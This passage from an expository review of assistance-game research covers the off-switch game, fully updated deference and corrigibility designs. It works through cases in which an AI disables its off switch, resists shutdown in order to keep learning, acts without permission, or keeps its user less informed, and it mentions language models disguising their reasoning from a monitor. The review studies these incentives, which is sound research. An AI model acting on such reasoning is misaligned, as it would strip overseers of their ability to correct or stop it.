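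Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the coordination POMDP needs only $|S| \cdot |\Theta|$ hidden states. In most team problems, each player builds up a private history of observations, and the coordinator has to track all the possible histories. Here the only private fact is $\theta$, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state, the assistant's belief and, for the human, $\theta$.

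The number of actions is the difficulty. A rule assigns one of $|A^H|$ actions to each of $|\Theta|$ parameters, so there are $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$ rules, and the coordinator chooses among

$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \cdot |A^R|$$

combinations. With two ingredients, each player has three actions (prepare either ingredient or do nothing). Two recipes give 27 combinations, and six recipes give 2,187.

Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid listing the rules. Planning runs backwards from the end, so when the algorithm evaluates a plan for the robot, it already has the plan's later steps and their values. A human who knows $\theta$ can therefore work out the best response directly. If $p$ is a plan that starts with the robot's action $a^R$ and continues with $p(a^H)$ after the human does $a^H$, its value is

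$$\alpha_p(s,\theta) = R(s,\theta) + \gamma \max_{a^H} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a^H,a^R)\, \alpha_{p(a^H)}(s',\theta)$$

The maximum is taken separately for each $\theta$. With six recipes and three human actions, the algorithm compares three actions six times instead of trying all 729 rules. Only the robot's own $|A^R|$ actions are left to choose between, and each step of planning takes less time and memory by a factor of about $|A^H|^{|\Theta|}$. The result is still optimal. Malik and colleagues timed both methods on the game with two ingredients:

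| Recipes | Combinations in the coordination POMDP | Standard method | Malik and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the new method took five seconds, while the standard method had not finished after two hours. The new method also works for humans who make mistakes. For them, it replaces the maximum with an average over the human's actions, weighted by how likely the human is to choose each one given its value.

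### What the best pair does

In the solutions to the cooking game, the human's first move signals which dish they want. A sandwich takes two units of bread and one of meat, and soup takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. A human who wants soup starts with tomatoes, and a human who wants a sandwich does nothing on the first turn. Doing nothing would waste time for someone cooking alone, but here it rules out soup, whereas starting with bread or meat would leave the robot unsure.

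The human's doing nothing is evidence that they don't want soup only because the robot knows that a human who wanted soup would have reached for the tomatoes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe it as a distinctive feature of assistance games that the change in the robot's belief depends on the human's entire policy as well as the action the human took.

In Malik and colleagues' tests with three ingredients, the human and robot always made the right meal when they used the best joint strategy. When the human instead cooked as if alone and the robot inferred the recipe from the human's actions, they failed up to half the time.

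The joint solution is weak because nobody can program the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call it "clearly infeasible in reality" to have both players follow a set coordination policy. In a harder version with four recipes, Malik and colleagues' pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time when the simulated human signaled. Without signaling, they succeeded about 70% of the time if the human was otherwise rational and about 40% if not. A small pilot study, which Malik and colleagues call very preliminary, suggested that real people do teach robots in this way. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study players who interact repeatedly, and give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for this setting. They measure success by how far the players fall short of the best joint policies in hindsight.

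### Why not learn the reward first?

The usual alternative is to learn a reward function and then optimize it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people judge a system's outputs, and developers fit a reward model to those judgments and train the system to produce outputs that score well. Laidlaw and colleagues object that this approach leaves out both the back-and-forth between assistant and user and the assistant's uncertainty about what the user wants.

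Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered a game with a learning phase, in which the human demonstrates, and a deployment phase, in which the robot acts alone and gets no more evidence. They showed that the robot's best policy during deployment is to maximize the average reward under its belief about what the human wants. So separating learning from acting does no harm if all the evidence arrives before the robot has to act and the robot averages in this way.

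An assistant that keeps only the most likely reward function can do much worse than one that averages over the possible reward functions. In the file example, at 60% confidence, the first assistant deletes, with an expected reward of −34, while the second archives, with an expected reward of 5.2. If the user is available, an assistant that follows the assistance POMDP asks, which raises the expected reward to 9. A system that has already finished learning can't use the answer.

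Separating the stages also affects the demonstration itself. In another of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' examples, a human makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$. The robot initially treats every $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

Suppose $\theta = 0.49$. A human who considers only the first round makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that $\theta$ is below 0.5, uses the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, the robot responds with 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.02 in the first round and gains 4.1 in the second. In the best pair of policies, the human makes one of each whenever $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554), because in that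 range the total of 51 is more than 92 items of the preferred kind would be worth.

Averaged over every $\theta$, this improves the total only from 69 to about 69.3. The example proves that optimal demonstrations are not always the best ones, but it doesn't show that the difference is large. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a clearer advantage in a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn reward parameters. The optimal demonstration went straight to the best spot and stayed there. The instructive one also visited other good spots, and the robot that learned from it chose better routes afterwards.

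Shah and colleagues (2020) made the general case for assistance over reward learning in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*. In Garber and colleagues' summary, an assistant learns the reward and chooses actions through a single policy, so behavior such as teaching and active learning can emerge without a designer adding it. Shah and colleagues emphasize that such an assistant asks relevant questions, acts while still uncertain, preserves options and learns from what people do.

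The examples above already show most of this. The file assistant asks only when the answer might change what it does. It wouldn't ask what the user wants done with files it can't reach, although a learner that only tries to reduce its uncertainty about the reward might. The assistant also learns from watching the user delete similar files. The cooking robot prepares the meat without waiting to find out which meal the human wants.

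*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compares two assistants in a puzzle game of doors, keys and gems. One picks a goal at random, weighted by how likely it believes each goal to be, and follows the best plan for that goal. The other chooses each action by what works best on average across all the goals. When the quickest route to the most likely goal would make another likely goal unreachable, the averaging assistant keeps both within reach. But in one puzzle where the inferred goals were wrong, it failed, while the randomizing assistant sometimes happened to help.

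A system trained on a learned reward will still learn to ask questions if the people who judge its outputs reward good ones. But those people then have to decide when a question is worth the interruption, much as an engineer who adds a bonus for probing has to decide how much information is worth. In an assistance game, the value of a question follows from the stakes and the system's belief about what people want.

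### When the objective arrives later

Sometimes the assistant can't ask people what they want or learn it by watching them, but expects to find out eventually. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, call this a delayed specification game. One of their examples is preparing an empty restaurant for a range of orders before the first customer walks in. In their model, the human states the complete reward function at some random time $t$. Until then the assistant learns nothing about it, and afterwards it follows the best policy for the stated reward.

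What remains is how to behave in the meantime. Let $\bar R$ be the average of the possible reward functions, which serves as a stand-in for the true one. Turner and colleagues proved that the assistant's normalized expected reward is

$$(1-\gamma)\, E\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{t} \gamma^i \bar R(s_i)\Big] + E\big[\gamma^{t+1}\, \mathrm{POWER}(s_t)\big]$$

The first term is the stand-in reward that the assistant collects before it learns the true objective. The second term contains POWER$(s)$, which measures how well the assistant could do from state $s$ onwards, averaged over the objectives the human might have. The best plan trades off the two terms.

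The solution is especially simple if the chance of hearing the objective is the same at every step. Call it $p$. The assistant can then treat the waiting period as an ordinary MDP with discount factor $(1-p)\gamma$ and reward

$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar R(s) + p\,E[V^*_R(s)]$$

where $V^*_R(s)$ is the value of the state once the true reward $R$ is known.

Suppose a workshop robot can permanently set up a machine for one of two products but doesn't yet know which one the customer wants. If each is equally likely, the set-up machine earns an average of 6 a day, because it earns 10 if the product is right and 2 if it is wrong. An adjustable machine earns only 5 a day, but once the robot learns the answer, it can set the machine up correctly and earn 10 a day from the next day on. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$, on the day the robot learns the answer, the set-up machine is worth 60 on average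 and the adjustable one 95, counting that day's earnings and all later ones. If $p$ is the chance of learning the answer on any given day, the robot should leave the machine adjustable when $5(1-p) + 95p > 6(1-p) + 60p$, which holds when $p$ is above 1/36, or about 2.8%. If the robot expects to wait longer than 36 days on average, it should guess which product the customer wants and set up the machine now.

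This gives a possible account of side effects, the damage that an agent does because its reward function doesn't mention it. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of an AI that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalize that. He had earlier helped to develop a general penalty, called attainable utility preservation (AUP), which replaces the ordinary reward $R_{env}$ with

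$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R_{env}(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big|$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could still do at another goal $i$ after taking action $a$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The agent loses reward for changing its ability to achieve the other goals. Surprisingly, the penalty produced careful behavior even when the other goals were random.

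Turner and colleagues tested AUP in two small gridworlds, simulated worlds made of squares. In one, the agent could reach its goal quickly by pushing a crate into a corner, but it could never get the crate out again. In the other, it had to avoid bumping into a person who was pacing back and forth. The agent received the true objective at step 10 of 20, and its score combined the true reward before that point with the best reward still achievable after it. They compared the AUP agent with one that optimized only the original reward.

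On 1,000 random objectives, the AUP agent scored higher 78% of the time in the crate world, by 15.59 on average. In the world with the person, it scored higher only 49% of the time, and the median difference was about zero. Turner and colleagues don't know why the results differ. One possibility is that bumping into someone closes off few options, even though it does harm. When the true objective was to reach the goal without the side effect, the AUP agent led by 472 and 495 in the two worlds, but it had been designed to pass those tests. When the true objective was the exact opposite, it fell behind by only 2 and 20.

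The theory supports AUP only loosely. Turner and colleagues' solution resembles AUP's penalty, but they didn't derive AUP from it, and AUP also discourages gains in ability, which would be good under their theorem. Designers would also have to specify how likely each possible objective is, which may be almost as hard as specifying the right one.

A more serious problem is that the options in the formula belong to the assistant. The model assumes that the human's message arrives whatever the assistant does, so it leaves out the possibility that the assistant gains options by making itself hard to correct. Turner and colleagues warn about this, and the off-switch game models a version of it. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) focuses on the human's options instead. Its assistant tries to increase how much the human's actions affect what happens. It does not estimate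 the human's goal, which can be hard to infer in complicated settings. This approach did better than earlier methods of the same kind on simple benchmarks and also worked in the cooperative cooking game Overcooked.

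## Does an uncertain agent accept being switched off?

A capable assistant might be able to block human correction, for example by disabling its own off switch. An agent with a fixed objective has a reason to do this, because it usually can't achieve the objective while off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether uncertainty about the objective removes that reason.

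### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to a human, where $U$ may be negative. The human knows $U$, and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- act without the human's permission, for example by disabling the switch, which yields $U$;
- switch itself off, which yields 0;
- defer, which means proposing the action and waiting while the human either allows it (yielding $U$) or switches the robot off (yielding 0).

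A rational human allows the action when $U$ is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. Deferring therefore yields whichever is larger, $U$ or 0, and its expected value satisfies

$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\,0)$$

The right side is the best the robot can do without the human. Deferring can't be worse, because $\max(U,0)$ is never below either $U$ or 0. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, deferring is strictly better, however confident the robot is.

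The difference between the two sides is the value of information about whether the action is good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proof to the theorem that free information never hurts.

The robot accepts being switched off only because it treats the human's decision as evidence about $U$. If the switch were equally likely to be triggered whether the action was good or bad, as it might be by a lightning strike, deferring would never beat the better of acting and switching itself off.

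### When the human makes mistakes

Suppose the action is worth +10 if the human wants it and −20 if not, and the robot is 80% sure that the human wants it. Acting is worth 4. Deferring to a human who never errs is worth 8, because the human blocks the bad cases. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability $\varepsilon$, deferring is worth

$$0.8(1-\varepsilon)\cdot 10 \;-\; 0.2\,\varepsilon\cdot 20 \;=\; 8 - 12\varepsilon$$

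so the robot should defer when $\varepsilon$ is below one third. If the robot is 99% sure, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth $9.9 - 10.1\varepsilon$. Now the robot should defer only if the human errs less than about 2% of the time.

| Probability that the action is good | Act | Defer to a perfect human | Deferring is best if the error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −5 | 5 | 33% |
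| 67% | 0 | 6.7 | 50% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

The robot tolerates the most human error when it is indifferent between acting and switching itself off, which happens when the odds that its action is good are two to one. At those odds, it is worth deferring to any human who is right more than half the time. If the action has only a 50% chance of being good, a robot that doesn't trust the human switches itself off.

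Free information never hurts, but deferring to an unreliable human can, because a robot that defers also gives up the decision. Deferring is worthwhile exactly when the human's objection would change the robot's mind. Suppose the human errs 10% of the time and reaches for the switch. A robot that was 80% sure the action was good is now only 31% sure, and agrees that it should stop. A robot that was 99% sure is still 92% sure. By its own estimate, going ahead is worth 7.5 and the human has probably made a mistake.

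Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain about $U$ should defer only to a human who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the robot estimates the human's preferences from what the human communicates. If the human is not fully rational, a robot that is certain will disable the switch.

A single error rate is a crude description of a person, who is more likely to misjudge a close call than a disaster. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore also consider a human who allows the action with probability $\pi(U) = 1/(1+e^{-U/\beta})$, where a larger $\beta$ means more mistakes. If the robot's belief about $U$ is Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of deferring over the next best choice is

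$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] \;-\; |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

where $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$ and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if the human overruled it at random. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the human's decision responds to $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example of a case where $\Delta$ is negative is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

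Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both the Gaussian belief and the particular formula for human error. They show that five numbers are enough to determine the robot's best choice: the probability that the action is good, its average value if good, its average value if bad, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each of the two cases. Separating the last two matters. Let $\varepsilon_+$ be the chance that the human blocks a good action and $\varepsilon_-$ the chance that the human allows a bad one. For the robot that is 99% sure, deferring is worth

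$$9.9(1-\varepsilon_+) - 0.2\,\varepsilon_-$$

A confident robot is most willing to defer to the people who supervise it least. It has a reason to bypass a human who catches every bad action but also blocks 3% of the good ones, but never one who approves everything, because deferring to that person has the same result as acting.

### Costly answers and misheard answers

The game assumes that asking the human carries no penalty. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main results need this assumption. As in the file example, if asking carries any penalty, a confident enough agent acts without asking. Suppose a good action is worth +10, a bad one is worth −20, and asking a human who always judges correctly carries a penalty of 1. The robot then stops asking once it is more than 95% sure that the action is good.

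This is less alarming than it may look, because in the game, acting without permission and disabling the switch are a single move. A real robot could start work without asking and leave its switch intact. The burden of asking explains only why it might not ask. It would have a reason to disable the switch only if it also expected people to press the switch wrongly too often, or expected the interruption itself to do a lot of harm.

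In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) gives two further reasons why an agent might not defer. One is that it may misunderstand the answer, which reduces the value of asking just as much as a mistaken answer would. Neth uses an example from Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors, in which an assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman named Alice. Suppose the assistant thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking immediately is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant misreads her yes-or-no answer with probability $\delta$, asking is worth $40.5 - 41\delta$, so it should book without asking once $\delta$ exceeds about 1.2%. In Russell's original version, the range is −40 to 60, asking is worth 18 and booking immediately is worth 10, so the assistant should still ask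 even if it misreads Alice up to about 31% of the time.

Neth's other reason is that an agent may not value learning at all. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximizes expected reward and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Designers might prefer an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and such agents sometimes avoid evidence that could mislead them. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real agent can only approximate it and may know this. Neth points out that an agent with any doubt about its own updating should refuse free information in some situation.

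That argument has less force in the off-switch game than in decisions generally. A robot that defers doesn't need to update its beliefs, since the human makes the choice. If the human never errs, deferring is at least as good as the alternatives in every case, so even a robot that cared only about the worst case could defer. If the human errs 10% of the time and the robot is 80% sure that acting is good, the chance of losing 20 is 20% if the robot acts and 2% if it defers. A robot that is especially averse to that loss would rather defer than act, though it might prefer switching itself off to either. Neth's point about misreading is stronger, because it applies to an ordinary agent that maximizes expected reward.

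### Fully updated deference

The most influential objection to relying on uncertainty comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an uncertain AI that observes people will gradually learn what they want, and that its reason to defer will fade as it learns. In the table above, a robot that goes from 80% to 99% confidence stops tolerating a human who errs 30% of the time, and then one who errs 3% of the time, even though the human hasn't become any less reliable.

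The objection also applies before the AI has learned anything. An AI might consider three possible goals and start to pursue the first. When its programmers move toward the shutdown button, it concludes that one of the other two must be right. If fully achieving the right goal is worth 10 and work on the wrong one is worth nothing, then picking one of the two remaining goals, or dividing its effort equally between them, is worth 5. If people could achieve 6 by themselves, the AI should let them shut it down, even though it would pursue any given goal better than they would.

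But the AI could also avoid shutdown, find out which goal is right, and then pursue it. If learning reduces the payoff by 1, this option is worth 9. The AI doesn't yet know which goal is right, but knowing that it will find out gives it a reason to resist shutdown. In the game studied by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$. They warn that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act.

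A designer can't avoid this problem by making the AI believe that it will never learn more from people. *Problem of fully updated deference* explains why. The AI defers because it expects people to pursue the right goal, and that expectation also lets it work out the goal by watching them. If it thinks their behavior has nothing to do with the right goal, it has no reason to leave the decision to them. In *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe an AI that works out in advance where its learning will lead and then ignores people who try to tell it that the learning has gone wrong.

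One reply is that a well-informed agent needs less correction. When the robot is 99% sure and the human errs 5% of the time, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring about 9.4, so the human does better on average if the robot bypasses the switch. In the example with three goals, people end up with 9 instead of 6.

The reply assumes that the agent's confidence is justified. If actions that the robot considers 99% likely to be good are good only 80% of the time, acting is actually worth 4, while deferring to the same human is worth 7.4. The robot would bypass the switch in exactly the cases where people need it. The reply also assumes that the true objective is among those the agent considers, and that people know nothing else important that the agent doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot that knows someone's preferences perfectly may not know a fact that would show its plan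 is disastrous.

Russell and Yudkowsky debated this in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). Russell argued that an AI which starts with a broad range of possible objectives would become certain of a terrible one only if its designers had ruled out all the others. He added that an objective that was wrong by 0.1% would still give people at least 99.9% of what they could have had. Yudkowsky replied that the AI doesn't need to become certain. It stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth gathering, and he expects any learning rule that people know how to write down to have settled far from human values by then. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, concluded that they disagreed mainly about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody could correct.

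Russell also argued that "stay on and keep observing" is just another action that the AI can propose and a human can refuse. A rational, informed human would not press the button to get 6 if leaving the AI on would give them 9. If they press it anyway, either they have made a mistake or the right goal isn't one of the AI's three. An AI that gives the second possibility no probability has to conclude that the human made a mistake, but one that takes it seriously has a reason to stop, even after working out which of the three goals fits best.

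The comparison also depends on what happens after the shutdown. A comment on *Problem of fully updated deference* points out that people could restart an improved version instead of managing without AI. If that raised the value of shutdown from 6 to 9.5, the AI would accept being switched off.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that the possibility of human override is a drawback for any "settled" agent, meaning one that is confident in both its goal and its own competence. An agent that knows exactly what people want but expects to make mistakes in doing it still benefits from having someone who can stop it. Clark adds that a settled agent's benevolent goal gives people only limited protection. The goal rules out harming them, but the agent can still make them less likely to use their veto, for example by becoming indispensable to them.

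### Accepting correction without uncertainty

Two recent proposals try to make an agent accept correction no matter how much it knows about the objective. Both start from five conditions that Soares and colleagues set out in 2015 for a "corrigible" agent. Such an agent shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent people from asking, doesn't cause its own shutdown, builds only successors that also accept shutdown, and otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

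Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single reward with five, in order of priority:

1. deference, which is +1 for waiting for the human and −1 for acting alone or switching itself off;
2. keeping the off switch usable;
3. telling the truth, which is +1 if everything the agent says is true and −1 otherwise;
4. avoiding irreversible effects, with a version of attainable utility preservation that works on beliefs;
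5. the ordinary task reward, which always lies between $-B$ and $B$.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum with weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5$, and the gaps between the weights are large enough to enforce the order. For example, waiting instead of acting gains $2\alpha_1$. At worst it gives up $2\alpha_3$ in truthfulness, $\alpha_4$ in side effects and $2B\alpha_5$ in task reward. The agent therefore always waits if

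$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

In the example with +10 and −20, $B$ is 20, so the reward for waiting must exceed a swing of 40 in task reward. The 0.3 difference that led the 99% confident robot to bypass a human who errs 5% of the time is then too small to change its decision. Nayebi proves that, with suitable weights, the agent defers regardless of what it and the human each know or how often the human errs. Further results extend the guarantee to many steps and to successors, and give an upper bound on the probability of failure when the agent has learned the five rewards imperfectly. The bound falls as the gaps between the weights widen.

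The drawback is that the agent also defers when it shouldn't. If the human errs 90% of the time and the agent is 80% confident in its action, deferring is worth −2.8, while acting is worth 4. Nayebi shows that corrigibility and benefit to the human are logically independent, since an agent can wait for permission, receive it, and then do something harmful. To guarantee that the human doesn't lose on average, Nayebi has to assume that the human switches the agent off whenever the available evidence favors doing so, and that switching it off is not itself harmful on average.

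*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) starts from any ordinary goal and changes how the agent receives reward for it. The paper uses "updates" to include both shutdown and a change of goal. In Hudson's example, an agent is heading for a target and may receive a shutdown request on the way. It can make a detour to press a button that blocks such requests. Suppose reaching the target earns a reward of 10, the detour reduces the reward by 1, and a request arrives half the time on the direct route.

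The first step is to let the agent refuse requests without penalty. This makes the button pointless, because going straight to the target and refusing is worth 10, while the detour is worth 9. The second step is to reward each choice with the value it would have had if the agent refused all updates, whether or not it does refuse. The third is to add a small bonus for accepting, here 0.1.

| Choice | Original value | Reward after the transformation |
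|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button, refuse requests | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button, accept requests | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now takes the direct route and accepts any request to shut down. It receives its reward as soon as it chooses an action and gives no weight to later rewards, so it loses nothing if people change its goal afterwards. It can still act sensibly over the long term because the values in the table already include the future consequences of each choice under the original goal. Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and leads to the same performance as the original until an update request arrives. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't value its own survival and that an agent's goal affects the world only through its actions.

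In simple gridworlds, standard training produced agents that avoided correction, and transforming the reward prevented this. Hudson also described the new goal to language models in a prompt, which greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to avoid being caught by a monitor and shut down. These models were only prompted with the goal and were not trained on the transformed reward.

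The method relies on good estimates of what would happen if the agent refused an update. It also assumes that disrupting the update channel in any way would leave the agent at least slightly worse off. Hudson notes that its main advantage over the off-switch game is that the agent doesn't already have to be trying to satisfy human preferences. For the same reason, the transformation doesn't improve a bad goal, so people still have to notice the problem and send the correction.

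The three designs behave differently when the action is 99% likely to be good and the human errs 5% of the time. The uncertain robot bypasses the human. Nayebi's agent proposes the action and waits. Hudson's agent goes ahead without asking, unless its original goal gives it a reason to ask, but stops if told to. Only the uncertain robot considers whether the person at the switch is a good judge, so the designers of the other two have to keep the switch away from anyone who isn't, such as a toddler.

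## What if the human also sees only part of the situation?

In the off-switch game, the human knows whether the robot's action is good. In practice, an assistant often has information that its supervisor lacks. A coding agent may have read files that its user has never opened, and a robot may have sensors that its operator can't read. The information needed for a good decision is then split between the assistant and the supervisor.

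### Two agents with different information

Researchers model this situation as a decentralized POMDP, or Dec-POMDP, in which several agents share a reward function but receive separate observations. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies the version with one human and one assistant. When their actions $a^H$ and $a^R$ lead to state $s'$, the human observes $o^H$ and the assistant observes $o^R$ with probability $O(o^H,o^R \mid s',a^H,a^R)$. As in other assistance games, only the human knows the reward parameter $\theta$. A solution is a pair of policies, each of which can use only what that player has seen and done.

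The assistant can no longer plan using only a belief about the state of the world. Its best action depends on what the human will do, which depends on what the human has seen, so the assistant also needs probabilities for the human's observations. The human has to think about the assistant in the same way. Actions can carry information, because a player who knows the other's policy can work out what the other must have seen. If the players could tell each other everything they had seen, they would hold the same belief and face an ordinary POMDP again. Otherwise, finding the best pair of policies is much harder (NEXP-hard in general).

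### The partially observable off-switch game

Garber and colleagues added private observations to the off-switch game. The assistant can still act without permission, wait for the human's decision or switch itself off, but neither player may know for certain whether the action is good. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files. The user's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant has code that works on only one of them. The user knows the version, the assistant knows the type of code, and all four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth:

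| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so the user agrees. The expected payoff is $(-1+5)/4 = 1$.

The assistant does better by running legacy code without asking and asking first only when the code is modern. Running legacy code gains 3 on one version and loses only 1 on the other. A user who knows this policy can infer that the code is modern whenever the assistant asks, and agrees only on version 2.0. The expected payoff is $(3-1+5)/4 = 7/4$, and Garber and colleagues show that no other pair of policies does as well. So an assistant that shares its user's goal may act without permission even when the user is perfectly rational.

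Garber and colleagues explain that only the robot lacks information in the original off-switch game, so this case can't arise there. Their more general result concerns redundant observations, meaning ones that add nothing to what the other player's observations reveal about the state. The assistant can always wait without lowering the expected payoff if its own observations are redundant, and it never needs to wait if the human's are. The decision can therefore be left to a player who knows everything relevant that the other knows, even if that player doesn't know the full state.

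Communication can make one player's observations redundant. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, it could always wait, and the expected payoff would rise to 2. If the user could instead tell the assistant the version, the assistant could decide alone, and the expected payoff would also be 2.

### How more information can reduce deference

It would be natural to expect the assistant to wait more often if the human knew more. Garber and colleagues give a counterexample with three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

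| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first, the user sees only the first digit of the version number. Running the code on version 1.0 or 1.1 loses 0.75 on average, so the user refuses for those versions and agrees for version 2.0. The assistant's best policy is always to wait, which has an expected payoff of 1.

If the user can see the full version number, they can agree on version 1.1, where code B works, and refuse on version 1.0, where it does great damage. The same rule fails for code A, because the user would reject it on version 1.0, where it gains 1, and accept it on version 1.1, where it loses 2. If the assistant still waited every time, the expected payoff would be 7/6. If it instead runs code A without asking and waits only with code B, it still loses 2 with code A on version 1.1 but gains the 1 on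 version 1.0, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3. The user does better than with less information, and the assistant waits half as often.

Taking information away from the assistant can also make it wait less. In another example, an assistant offers to fix bugs for a programmer, who may be a novice or an expert. Only the programmer knows which:

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
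| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An assistant that can tell "few", "some" and "many" bugs apart should act alone only when there are many, since its help is then good for everyone. Otherwise it should wait, and the expert will refuse. An assistant that can't tell "some" from "many" has to do the same thing in both cases. Acting alone in both lowers the payoff by only 1 when an expert has some bugs, so the assistant should now wait only when there are few.

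In both examples, new information changes the set of situations in which the players can arrange for the action to happen. More information for either player never lowers the best achievable payoff, but the best arrangement may involve more waiting or less. The same is true of communication. In one family of examples, an assistant that can't send messages always waits. If it can send one of two messages, it waits only in two cases, which can be arbitrarily rare. With a third message, it can report everything it has seen and go back to waiting in every case.

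Nayebi designed an agent that avoids this problem because its reward for waiting outweighs anything it could gain by acting alone. In the first file deletion game, an agent that always waited silently would earn 1 instead of 7/4. But Nayebi's version of the game allows messages, so an agent that waited and truthfully told the user which code it had could earn 2.

### When the human misreads the question

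In the first file deletion game, the user has to realize that being asked means the code is modern. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows what can happen when a person doesn't draw such a conclusion. A warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed, which the operator can't see. The retrieval is worth 430 to the operator if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is unsafe, so the retrieval appears to be worth

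$$0.7 \cdot 430 - 0.3 \cdot 840 = 49$$

An operator who treats the question as routine will let the robot continue, because 49 is more than 0. The robot can predict this, so asking would only lower the payoff by 100. It goes ahead without asking, and will probably topple the stack.

If the operator knows that the robot asks only when the shelf is unsafe, the question is a reason to stop the robot. The robot isn't sure how much this operator minds accidents, but asking is worthwhile if the chance that the operator would stop it is above $100/840$, or about 12%. In the example that chance is 50%, and a shared understanding of the question raises the expected payoff by 96. An operator who doesn't understand the question as a warning will intervene only if they already thought the shelf was more than about 34% likely to be unsafe. Tong suggests designing the interface so that questions are credible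 warnings or are rare enough to be informative. If the robot asked about every shelf, its questions wouldn't help the operator tell which shelves were unsafe.

Users who ignore what the assistant's behavior reveals can also make worse decisions when they know more. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, hiding a detail from such a user raises the expected payoff from 1/3 to 1/2. Without the detail, the user approves the action in more situations, and the assistant can switch itself off in the bad ones. An assistant trying to help may therefore have an incentive to keep the user less informed.

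### Three reasons to hide information

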